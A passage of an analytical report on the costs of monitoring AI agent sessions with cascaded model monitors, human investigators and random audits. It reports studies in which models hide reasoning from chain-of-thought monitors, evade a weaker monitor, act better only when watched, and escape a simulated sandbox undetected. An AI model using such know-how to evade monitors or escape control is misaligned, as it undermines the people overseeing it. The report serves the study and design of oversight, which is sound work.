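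## Comparing and combining the three kinds of monitor

In the reference case, the cheapest option combines all three kinds of monitor and costs about $850 per caught incident. A weaker model screens every session, a frontier model reads only the flagged sessions, and people investigate the alerts that remain. Having people investigate all the weaker model's alerts costs almost three times as much per catch, and having people read every session costs about 130 times as much.

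Every recall, false alarm rate and price behind this table is an assumption:

| Option | Assumed recall | Assumed false alarm rate | Caught | Total cost | Cost per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People read everything | 90% | 0% | 90 | $10,000,000 | $111,111 |
| Weaker model | 70% | 0.5% | 70 | $172,085 | $2,458 |
| Frontier monitor on everything | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | $432,697 | $4,808 |
| Cascade | 85.5% | 0.1% | 85.5 | $72,598 | $849 |

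Human readers and the frontier monitor catch the same number of incidents, but the readers cost 23 times as much. The frontier monitor catches 20 more incidents than the weaker model and raises a fifth as many false alarms. It still costs more per catch than the weaker model because it costs $0.40 per session to run, or $400,000 a month.

That $0.40 may be too low for a frontier model that reads everything, since it is a fifth of the agent's own compute cost. At $2 per session, the frontier monitor would cost about $22,600 per catch and the cascade about $1,800, because the cascade rarely uses the expensive model.

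### How the cascade works

1. The weaker model reads all million sessions for $20,000. It uses a much looser threshold than when it works alone, so it flags 95% of incidents and 5% of harmless sessions. That is 95 incidents and 49,995 harmless sessions.
2. The frontier monitor reads those 50,090 sessions at $0.40 each, for $20,036. It keeps 90% of the incidents (85.5 on average) and 2% of the harmless sessions (about 1,000).
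3. People investigate the remaining 1,085 alerts at $30 each, for $32,562.

The organisation can afford the loose threshold because a false alarm from the weaker model now costs 40 cents to check instead of $30. Having people investigate everything the weaker model flagged at that threshold would cost $1.5 million a month.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) gives a general formula for the running cost of a cascade, which is the sum of each stage's price multiplied by the share of cases that reach it. Here that is $0.02 + 5% × $0.40, or about $0.04 per session. The saving depends on how many cases the first stage can settle. In the paper's example, the first detector sent 42.6% of cases to the next stage, and the cascade cost 72% as much as running every detector on every case.

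### If the two monitors make the same mistakes

The cascade's recall of 85.5% is 95% multiplied by 90%. This assumes that the two monitors miss incidents independently, so that the frontier monitor is equally likely to catch an incident whether the weaker model flags it or misses it, but real monitors probably miss many of the same incidents.

In a cascade, this kind of overlap helps. If the five incidents that the weaker model misses are among the ten that the frontier monitor would have missed anyway, the cascade catches 90. If the frontier monitor would have caught all five, the cascade catches 85. *Conformal Cascade* (2026), which studies question-answering cascades, uses the same worst case, in which the stages' error rates add up. The cost per catch stays between $808 and $854, so whether the two monitors' errors are independent matters little for this result.

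The calculation assumes that the weaker model also flags every harmless session that the frontier monitor would wrongly flag. The frontier monitor therefore raises about 1,000 false alarms in the cascade, the same number as if it read every session. If the two models' false alarms were independent too, only about 50 would reach people, and each catch would cost about $516.

A bigger risk is that the weaker model's recall is much lower than 95%. The frontier monitor reviews only the sessions that the weaker model flags, so an attacker who learns to evade the weaker model gets past both. If the weaker model flagged only half of the incidents, the cascade would catch 45. The cost per catch would be about $1,590, which would still look better than any other option in the table.

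### Tests of real cascades

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested a cascade for spotting requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe cleared prompts with low scores and flagged those with high scores, and a language model decided the rest, about 8% of the total. The cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or the model alone, although the error bars are wide. One version beat Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The researchers warn that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defences.

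Cascades have also worked well on general benchmarks. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) found that two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model available for the same budget. However, benchmark accuracy is weak evidence of recall when one session in 10,000 contains an incident.

A poor first stage can make a cascade ineffective. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on 108 coding-agent runs with a violation and 108 matching runs without one, all generated by language models. The cascade began with 847 pattern-matching rules, which could clear or flag a step without consulting the AI judge.

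| Monitor | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 86% | 78% |
| AI judge (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95% | 6% |
| Cascade of the two | 76% | 44% |

The cascade had lower recall than either of its parts and nearly eight times as many false alarms as the judge alone. In the reference case, by contrast, the weaker model can't alert people on its own, so the frontier monitor can correct the weaker model's false alarms, but not its misses.

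A disadvantage of the reference design is that the frontier monitor can dismiss any alert. The organisation could use the upper threshold from Kramár and colleagues to send the weaker model's strongest alerts straight to people. These are the 5,070 alerts it raises when it works alone, and they include 70 incidents. If the frontier monitor judged only the less certain cases, the system would catch 92.5 incidents for about $217,800. The seven additional catches depend on the two models making independent errors. If the frontier monitor would have kept all 70 incidents anyway, people would investigate more false alarms without catching more incidents.

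Some methods let an organisation choose a recall target and then look for the cheapest thresholds that meet it. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) describes such targets for cascades that filter documents, and measures recall against the output of the more expensive model. In agent monitoring, this measure would overstate recall because the frontier monitor itself misses incidents. A cascade that kept 95% of the frontier monitor's 90 catches would catch only 85.5 of the 100 incidents.

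### Average and marginal cost

The marginal cost is the extra cost of each additional catch when an organisation strengthens its monitoring:

marginal cost per catch = (new total cost − old total cost) ÷ (new catches − old catches)

The cascade catches 85.5 incidents for $72,598. Running the frontier monitor on everything instead catches 4.5 more incidents and costs $360,099 more. Each additional catch therefore costs about $80,000, compared with the frontier monitor's average of $4,808 per catch.

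The cascade can also be made so cheap that it misses too many incidents. Suppose the weaker model used the same strict threshold as it does alone, and the frontier monitor again kept 90% of the incidents and 2% of the harmless sessions. The average cost would fall to $427 per catch, the lowest of any option here, but the cascade would catch only 63 incidents. Loosening the threshold would catch another 22.5, at about $2,000 each.

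| Change | Extra catches | Extra cost | Cost of each extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring → strict cascade | 63 | $26,918 | $427 |
| Strict cascade → original cascade | 22.5 | $45,680 | $2,030 |
| Original cascade → strongest alerts also go straight to people | 7 | $145,167 | $20,738 |
| Original cascade → frontier monitor on everything | 4.5 | $360,099 | $80,022 |

Some options can be ruled out because they cost more than another option and achieve less. Graves, McKinnon and colleagues call this "simple dominance" in *Re-interpreting the data on the cost and effectiveness of population screening*. The cascade dominates the weaker model alone. If errors are independent, sending the strongest alerts straight to people also dominates running the frontier monitor on everything, because it catches 2.5 more incidents for half the money.

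### The sixth cancer test

A 1975 study of colon cancer screening is a famous example of how an average can mislead. Neuhauser and Lewicki examined a programme that tested stool samples for hidden blood. The American Cancer Society was recommending six tests. *Cost-effectiveness analysis* (Baker, 1999) sets out their calculation for 10,000 people, 72 of whom have cancer. Each test detects 11 out of 12 cancers, and only people who have tested negative so far take the next one. The costs include follow-up examinations, many of them for false positives.

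| Test | Cancers found by this test | Cost of this test | Cost per additional cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 66 | $77,550 | $1,175 |
| Second | 5.5 | $30,206 | $5,492 |
| Third | 0.458 | $22,527 | $49,150 |
| Fourth | 0.038 | $17,934 | $469,545 |
| Fifth | 0.003 | $15,038 | $4.7 million |
| Sixth | 0.0003 | $12,494 | $47.1 million |

Six tests cost an average of $2,441 per cancer found, about twice the figure for one test. The sixth test costs $47 million per additional cancer found, because the first five find almost all of them. According to Baker, the American Cancer Society later reduced the number of tests it recommended.

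The $47 million figure is disputed. Brown and Burrows (1990) replied to it in *The sixth stool guaiac test: $47 Million that never was*. In the same journal issue, Gatsonis (1990) suggested in *The long debate on the sixth guaiac test* that it was time to move on.

The figure is fragile. The number of cancers found by the sixth test is 72 × 11/12 × (1/12)⁵, so a modest error in the assumed detection rate changes it enormously. If each test detected only half of the remaining cancers, the sixth would find about 1.1 of them, at roughly $11,000 each for the same total cost. The calculation also assumes that repeated tests are independent. All six tests would miss a cancer that never bleeds, while later tests might find more of the cancers that bleed only occasionally. Running the same monitor twice on one session has the same problem, because whatever caused it to miss an incident the first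 time is still there.

The case for using marginal costs holds without the sixth test. Graves and colleagues re-analysed an Australian comparison of bowel cancer screening programmes. A stool test every two years cost A$39,459 per year of life gained, and an X-ray examination every 15 years cost A$48,639, so the averages look similar. But the X-ray programme cost A$33 million more and gained only 15 more years of life, about A$2.2 million for each extra year. The original researchers had calculated only averages and recommended screening with colonoscopy. Graves and colleagues estimated that following this advice would waste A$17–87 million a year and lose years of life.

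### When another catch is worth paying for

Suppose one option costs C₁ and catches n₁ incidents, while a stronger one costs C₂ and catches n₂. If each additional catch prevents an expected loss of v, the stronger option is better when

(n₂ − n₁) × v > C₂ − C₁, which means that v > (C₂ − C₁) ÷ (n₂ − n₁).

The right-hand side is the marginal cost per catch. An organisation should therefore keep strengthening its monitoring as long as the next catch costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent.

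If each catch prevents $10,000 of harm, the original cascade is the best choice in the reference case. Its last 22.5 catches cost about $2,000 each, but each extra catch from the next step up costs about $21,000. The cascade also has the lowest combined cost of monitoring and missed incidents, at about $218,000, compared with $472,000 for the weaker model and $533,000 for the frontier monitor on everything.

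At $10,000 per catch, running the frontier monitor on everything beats the cascade if the weaker model's first pass flags fewer than about 60% of incidents. An organisation therefore needs to know the weaker model's recall before it chooses a cascade.

Cameron's *Economic Evaluation of Health Technology* applies the same rule to the cancer tests, using rounded numbers. If finding a case early is worth $100,000, screening should stop after two tests, because the third costs about $1.38 million and brings benefits worth $648,000. The average cost after three tests is only about $7,700 per case, so anyone who compared that average with $100,000 would keep testing.

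#### Severity

The value of a stronger monitor's additional catches depends on which incidents the weaker model misses. If those incidents tend to be subtle and serious, an additional catch could be worth far more than the average one, and using a single figure for v would undervalue the stronger monitor.

Using the frontier monitor only where mistakes are expensive may cost less per catch. Suppose 10% of agent sessions at the reference organisation have access to production systems, and these sessions contain half of the incidents. Running the frontier monitor on these sessions and the cascade on the rest would catch about 2.25 more incidents for about $36,000. That is $16,000 per additional catch, compared with $80,000 if the frontier monitor ran on every session, and the additional incidents caught are more likely to be serious.

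An organisation may also reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster it couldn't survive. People buy insurance for the same reason, even though on average it costs them more than it pays out. Baker makes a similar point about cancer screening, which reduces the risk for everyone who takes the test, including those who turn out healthy.

#### Late catches

A late catch prevents only part of the harm. If L is the full loss from an incident, s is the share that people can still prevent when they get the alert, and g is the value of preventing similar incidents later, then

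v = sL + g.

With L at $10,000, s at 25% and g at zero, a catch is worth $2,500, barely enough to justify the original cascade over the strict one. If the catch also leads to a repair that prevents two later incidents, it is worth $22,500, which would justify sending the strongest alerts straight to people. The first catch of a new kind of failure can be worth much more than the tenth, because by then the organisation already knows what to repair.

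Recall doesn't show whether a monitor raises its alerts in time. Felicia and colleagues counted the share of detected violations that each monitor flagged between the first forbidden step and three steps later. The AI judge managed this for 89% of its detections and the rules for only 23%, about the same as flagging a random step. Most of the rules' alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong. Combining these shares with recall gives the number of timely detections per 100 violations:

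| Monitor | Detected | Detected in time |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 86 | 20 |
| AI judge | 95 | 85 |
| Cascade of the two | 76 | 30 |

Premature alerts matter most for monitoring that runs during a session, because an investigator who looks then will find nothing wrong and may close the case. The judge's timing also varied with the type of violation. It flagged in time every destructive action it detected, but only 72% of the cases in which an agent gave itself extra permissions. Each category had only about 18 examples, so these percentages are rough.

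### Deterrence

Monitoring can also prevent incidents by making people less willing to cause them. An employee may decide not to ask an agent to copy customer data if someone is likely to notice, and an outside attacker may choose an easier target. Whether monitoring can deter an AI agent is less clear, because an agent that behaves better when it expects a review may still misbehave when it thinks nobody is looking.

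When monitoring deters incidents, there are fewer to catch, so the cost per caught incident rises. Suppose announcing the cascade halves the number of incidents in the reference case.

| | No deterrence | Half deterred |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents deterred | 0 | 50 |
| Incidents caught | 85.5 | 42.75 |
| Incidents missed | 14.5 | 7.25 |
| Total cost | $72,598 | $71,299 |
| Cost per catch | $849 | $1,668 |
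| Cost per incident caught or deterred | $849 | $769 |

The last row is the fairer measure, but it requires an estimate of how many incidents would otherwise have happened. A before-and-after comparison won't provide one if the agents changed between the two periods. The organisation could instead tell a random half of its teams about the monitoring while monitoring all of them equally, then compare the number of incidents in each half. At the reference organisation's scale, a month of data would probably be enough to detect a halving of incidents, but detecting a 10% reduction would take well over a year.

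Even a clear drop in recorded incidents may be misleading if employees have moved risky work to a tool that the organisation doesn't monitor, because the harm continues there. The comparison should therefore include other evidence of harm, such as customer complaints and unexplained data transfers.

Deterrence matters for the choice of monitor only if one option deters more than another. Someone planning to misuse an agent is unlikely to know whether the monitor's recall is 85% or 90%, so the $360,000 spent on running the frontier monitor on everything would probably add little deterrence. Visible consequences for people who are caught might deter misuse more.

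### What random human audits are worth

Random audits do very badly on cost per catch. After the cascade has run, about 999,000 sessions remain that nobody has investigated, and they contain 14.5 missed incidents. If people read a random 3,000 of them for $30,000 and recognised 90% of the incidents they saw, each catch would cost about $765,000.

Audits are mainly valuable for finding failures that nobody thought to test for. Suppose a software update caused 1,000 incidents a month of a new kind that the cascade never flags. An audit of 3,000 sessions would have about a 93% chance of finding at least one. If each incident cost $10,000, fixing the problem a month sooner because of the audit would prevent $10 million of harm. The $30,000 audit would therefore pay for itself if such failures began more often than about once every 310 months.

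The audit is much less useful against small failures. If the new problem caused only 50 incidents a month, the same audit would have about a 13% chance of finding at least one.

Random selection also makes audits hard to evade. An attacker can test an attack against a copy of the monitor until it works, but can't know which sessions people will read. Someone who used the same undetected attack in 1,000 sessions would face the same 93% chance that the audit would expose it, though a single use would almost certainly escape. The selection has to be random because auditors who choose sessions that look suspicious may repeat the monitors' mistakes.

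The organisation can get more from its auditors by dividing the sessions into two groups. The first contains the roughly 49,000 sessions that the weaker model flagged and the frontier monitor dismissed. They include 9.5 of the missed incidents, so reading a random sample of them costs about $57,000 per catch. That is expensive, but less than the $80,000 that each additional catch costs when the frontier monitor runs on everything. Auditors can also use the sample to check whether the frontier monitor is wrongly clearing the agents it reviews.

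The second group is the 950,000 sessions that the weaker model never flagged. They contain only five missed incidents, and finding one by reading sessions at random costs about $2.1 million. The organisation should still read some of them, because only these sessions can show what the weaker model missed.

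## How the cost changes as more agents are deployed

If the reference organisation ran a hundred times as many sessions and nothing else changed, each caught incident would cost about the same, but the monitoring bill would be a hundred times larger. The organisation would also need a hundred times as many investigators, which may be the harder problem, since hiring people takes longer than renting computers.

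As more agents are deployed, they also work for longer without stopping, the price of running a model falls, and newer models appear to be harder to monitor.

### What grows with the number of sessions

Running the cascade's two models and investigating its alerts costs $72,598 per million sessions at any scale. The table adds the fixed cost of two engineers, again at an assumed $20,000 a month each, and keeps the assumed error rates and prices constant.

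| Sessions a month | Alerts | Total cost | Cost per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,085 | $112,598 | $1,317 |
| 10 million | 10,854 | $765,980 | $896 |
| 100 million | 108,540 | $7.3 million | $854 |
| 1 billion | 1,085,400 | $72.6 million | $850 |

The cost per catch falls by a third between 1 million and 10 million sessions, then hardly changes. The cost of the engineers probably wouldn't stay fixed, because a larger deployment usually has more kinds of agents and more ways to fail.

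Spending on a better monitor is also easier to justify in a large deployment. If a $10 million research programme cut the cascade's false alarms by 90% while still catching the same incidents, it would save $2.7 million a month in investigations at 100 million sessions a month. The programme would pay for itself in under four months, compared with about 31 years at 1 million sessions a month.

Random audits also cost less per session as deployment grows, because the precision of an estimated miss rate depends mainly on how many sessions people read, not on the total number of sessions. Reading 300,000 unflagged sessions costs more than running the agents for a month if they run 1 million sessions in that month, but only 1.5% as much if they run 100 million. Reading all 300,000 in one month would still take about 310 people, so the organisation would probably spread the work over a year.

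Larger teams also cope better with alerts that arrive irregularly. With 1 million sessions a month, the cascade raises about 1.5 alerts an hour, enough to keep one person on duty busy about three-quarters of the time. Under a standard queueing model, with random arrivals and widely varying investigation times, an alert would wait almost an hour and a half on average. A hundred people handling a hundred times as many alerts would be equally busy, but an alert would rarely have to wait. This advantage disappears if a single fault makes thousands of agents misbehave at once.

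### Who would investigate 108,540 alerts?

Investigating 108,540 alerts a month at half an hour each takes 54,270 hours. That is full-time work for about 339 people, assuming each works 160 hours a month, or 424 if they spend only 80% of their time on alerts.

The alerts include 8,550 real incidents, which 27 people could investigate. The other 312 would spend the month opening harmless sessions. Lowering the false alarm rate therefore has a large effect at first, but much less once most of the false alarms are gone:

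| False alarm rate of the whole cascade | False alarms | Investigators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, as in the reference case | 99,990 | 339 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 58 |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 30 |
| 0% | 0 | 27 |

To reach 0.01%, the frontier model would have to keep only 0.2% of the harmless sessions it reads, down from 2%. The organisation could then pay up to 54 cents more than the current 40 cents for each session the frontier model reads and still break even. About 46% of alerts would be real, which might help investigators stay attentive.

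Even with no false alarms, the team would need at least 27 people, or 267 at a billion sessions a month. Reducing it further would require fewer incidents or less human work on each one. Grouping incidents by cause could help a lot, because copies of the same agent are likely to repeat the same mistake. If the 8,550 incidents had 300 causes and people fully investigated five examples of each, they would do 1,500 investigations, which is work for about five people. Someone would still have to repair the damage from the other 7,050 incidents.

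#### Automating the investigation

The organisation could also have AI investigate the alerts first. Suppose a triage system like AIDA cost $1 per alert, missed 3.1% of real incidents (AIDA's rate in its test), and passed on 10% of the false alarms. About 18,300 alerts would still need human review, which would take 57 investigators, and the cost per caught incident would fall from $849 to $563.

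The system would also dismiss about 265 real incidents a month. The organisation would save about $9,800 per dismissed incident, and each is assumed to cause $10,000 of harm, so the automation would roughly break even.

The case for automation is much stronger if the organisation can't hire 339 investigators. A team of 57 opening alerts at random would get through 17% of the queue and catch about 1,440 incidents. With the AI's help, they would catch about 8,285.

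### How fast agent use is growing

A hundredfold increase may not take long. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the median researcher at the company used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August, at API prices. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) put the figure at $2,400. Epoch AI also tracks this spending, and Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes the recent trend.

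If the reference organisation's sessions doubled every month, they would grow from 1 million to 100 million in less than seven months. The organisation would have to expand its team of investigators from three or four people to 339 over the same period. Spending can grow at a different rate from sessions, because a researcher's bill also rises when each session runs longer or uses a more expensive model.

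By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than the people. Even if every researcher had spent all their working time watching agents, they could have followed less than a third of the agents' work in real time.

Agent use is also growing among people who aren't researchers. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that between November 2025 and June 2026, median use among active users within the company rose 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department. Outside the company, *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the number of Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. A monitor's error rates may not carry over to these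 users, because an agent drafting contracts fails in different ways from one fixing code.

### What happened to reviewers when output grew

Code review gives some idea of what happens when agents produce work faster than people can check it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling code changes per engineer. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them.

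| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that an AI reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Changes that a person approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The number of changes with a written human comment therefore grew about 1.7 times, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. Approvals without comment grew about as fast as the amount of code. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many as before without comment.

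If the same thing happened to the cascade's alerts, with 3.1 times as many alerts and 1.5 times as many investigators, people could properly investigate only about 48% of them. If they dismissed the rest without looking, the cascade's recall would fall from 85.5% to about 41%.

At the company, the share of changes that developers later reversed and the number of follow-up fixes both stayed flat. AI review may have caught what people no longer did, or much of the earlier human review may have added little. Both measures count only problems that somebody noticed, so they wouldn't reveal a subtle security flaw. The results also come from a single company that strongly encouraged the use of AI.

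*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 open-source AI repositories and found that human review generally fell as evidence of automation increased. People reviewed about 80% of changes without detectable AI involvement. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate was below 30%. But even in early 2024, before agentic coding tools were in use, other people reviewed only about half of these contributors' changes, so automation explains only part of the gap.

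Adding AI reviewers doesn't remove the human work. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the changes they review are valid. Its interviews suggest that heavy review volume leads developers to adopt AI review, but its survey gives no sign that AI review makes that volume easy to handle.

### Longer sessions

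Agent use can also grow because each agent works longer without interruption. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions since an automatic check replaced approval prompts as the default in Claude Code. One engineer at the self-driving company Nuro usually runs three or four sessions at once. He once started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and left him three code changes to look at in the morning.

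Each interruption was also a chance for someone to notice a problem, though evidence on approval prompts suggests that people often didn't. Agents are also succeeding at longer tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March.

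Cost per session becomes misleading as sessions get longer. If agents do the same work in sessions nine times as long, there are a ninth as many sessions, and the monitor reads the same amount of text in total. The base rate of incidents per session rises only because each session contains more work. To compare costs over time, an organisation should therefore also report monitoring cost per hour or per token of agent work.

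Some costs do rise with length. A monitor that rereads the whole session after every step has to process

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1) ÷ 2

steps of text for a session of n steps. For 100 steps that is 5,050, and for 900 steps it is 405,450. The session is nine times as long, but the monitor reads about 80 times as much. Saving earlier calculations or reading only the new steps avoids much of this, although a monitor that reads only new steps may forget the instruction that makes the latest one a violation.

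Longer sessions also take longer to investigate. If the average investigation took an hour instead of half an hour, the team needed for 100 million sessions would double to 678 people.

The number of blocked actions can also become unmanageable. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of session transcripts at Gusto since mid-May contained at least one action that the automatic check had refused. At that rate, the reference organisation would have 100,000 such sessions a month, and investigating them all would cost $3 million. Automatic checking works because nobody has to investigate these blocks. Engineers at Nuro and Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, still don't let the check approve messages to other people, but there are far fewer of these to review.

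### Does cheaper inference solve the problem?

Cheaper inference lowers only part of the cost per catch. Of the cascade's $849 per catch, $468 is for running the two models and $381 is for people. If the same models became ten times cheaper to run, the cost per catch would fall to $428, and people would account for 89% of it. Even if the models were free, 100 million sessions would still need 339 investigators.

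Organisations also tend to use more AI as it gets cheaper or better. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Code changes per developer rose only about 1.7-fold, so spending per change rose more than tenfold. If an organisation's use of AI doubled every month, the extra use would cancel out a tenfold price cut in a little over three months.

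The greater benefit of lower prices is that they make a more thorough monitor affordable. At the reference case's current prices, running the frontier monitor on every session instead of using the cascade costs about $80,000 for each additional catch. With prices ten times lower, the comparison for 1 million sessions is:

| | Cascade | Frontier monitor on everything |
|---|---|---|
| Running the models | $4,004 | $40,000 |
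| Investigating alerts | $32,562 | $32,697 |
| Total | $36,566 | $72,697 |
| Caught | 85.5 | 90 |

Each additional catch would now cost about $8,000, less than the $10,000 of harm it would prevent, so the organisation should choose the frontier monitor. This would cost almost the same as the cascade at the old prices, but it would catch 4.5 more incidents.

### Newer models are harder to monitor

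The calculations so far assume that the monitor's recall stays the same, which is doubtful. Recall depends on the agents' monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes as how well others can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

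One such property is that models have needed to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, to solve hard problems. A monitor can read that text for signs of a harmful plan. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Newer models are also better at keeping a specified topic out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

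AISI also had models try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without raising an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

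These results suggest that an organisation shouldn't assume recall measured on last year's agents still holds for this year's, though they don't give the recall of any company's real monitoring.

#### What a fall in recall does to the cost per catch

Suppose the frontier model in the cascade gradually stops recognising incidents, while everything else stays the same. Per million sessions, running the models and investigating false alarms costs $70,033 regardless of how many incidents the cascade catches. If it catches c of them, the cost per catch is

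K = $30 + $70,033 ÷ c.

| Caught | Missed | Total cost | Cost per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85.5 | 14.5 | $72,598 | $849 |
| 60 | 40 | $71,833 | $1,197 |
| 42.75 | 57.25 | $71,316 | $1,668 |
| 20 | 80 | $70,633 | $3,532 |

Halving the recall nearly doubles the cost per catch, while the total bill falls slightly because the monitor flags fewer real incidents to investigate. The larger cost is the harm from missed incidents. At 100 million sessions a month, a fall in recall from 85.5% to 60% means 2,550 more missed incidents. At $10,000 each, the harm would come to $25.5 million, about three and a half times the cost of the cascade.

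The organisation might not notice that its monitor has got worse. If catches drop from 85.5 to 60 per million sessions, it could conclude that the agents have improved and now cause only 70 incidents. The cost per catch wouldn't show which had happened, because it also rises when agents become safer. Planting the same synthetic incidents before and after each change of model would at least show whether the monitor had got worse at finding those.

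### The optimistic case and the pessimistic case

In the optimistic case, monitors improve along with the agents. They can use the same advances in AI and spend as long as they need on a suspicious session. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer written reasoning is generally easier to monitor, and that the reinforcement learning it studied didn't materially reduce monitorability. It also suggests replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can be equally capable and easier to monitor, but it uses more compute overall.

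The switch could be worth paying for. If it raised the cost of each agent session by 10%, or 20 cents, and restored the cascade's recall from 60% to 85.5%, each additional catch would cost about $7,900. That is nearly ten times the cascade's average cost per catch, but still less than the assumed harm.

In the pessimistic case, agents learn to hide things faster than monitors learn to find them. *Loss of Oversight*, published in May by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how the foundations of AI oversight would probably erode without intervention. The December results suggest the same, and AISI sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves, although it still considers monitoring useful, 凤凰网 reports.

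OpenAI has also become less optimistic about monitoring models through their written reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Better basic training improved unwritten reasoning, and reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could improve control over writing. The researchers call these measures imperfect proxies, but they expect models to become harder to monitor this way as they become more intelligent. These findings don't directly contradict *Monitoring Monitorability*, because a model may be able to hide its reasoning without doing so in ordinary use.

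Google DeepMind also expects to need "increasingly costly measures" to contain and oversee its agents, according to a roadmap quoted by Srikumar and Nguyen.

At 100 million sessions a month, the reference organisation's figures differ widely between the two cases. Both assume that models cost a tenth as much to run and that agents cause the same number of incidents. In the optimistic case, recall rises to 90% and the false alarm rate falls to 0.01%, while in the pessimistic case, recall falls to 50% and the false alarm rate doesn't change.

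| | Current cascade | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught | 8,550 | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Missed | 1,450 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Investigators needed | 339 | 59 | 328 |
| Monitoring cost | $7.3 million | $1.0 million | $3.6 million |
| Cost per catch | $849 | $108 | $710 |
| Monitoring cost plus harm from missed incidents | $21.8 million | $11.0 million | $53.6 million |

Even in the pessimistic case, the cost per catch is lower than it is now, because the savings from cheaper models outweigh the effect of the lost catches. However, the number of missed incidents more than triples.
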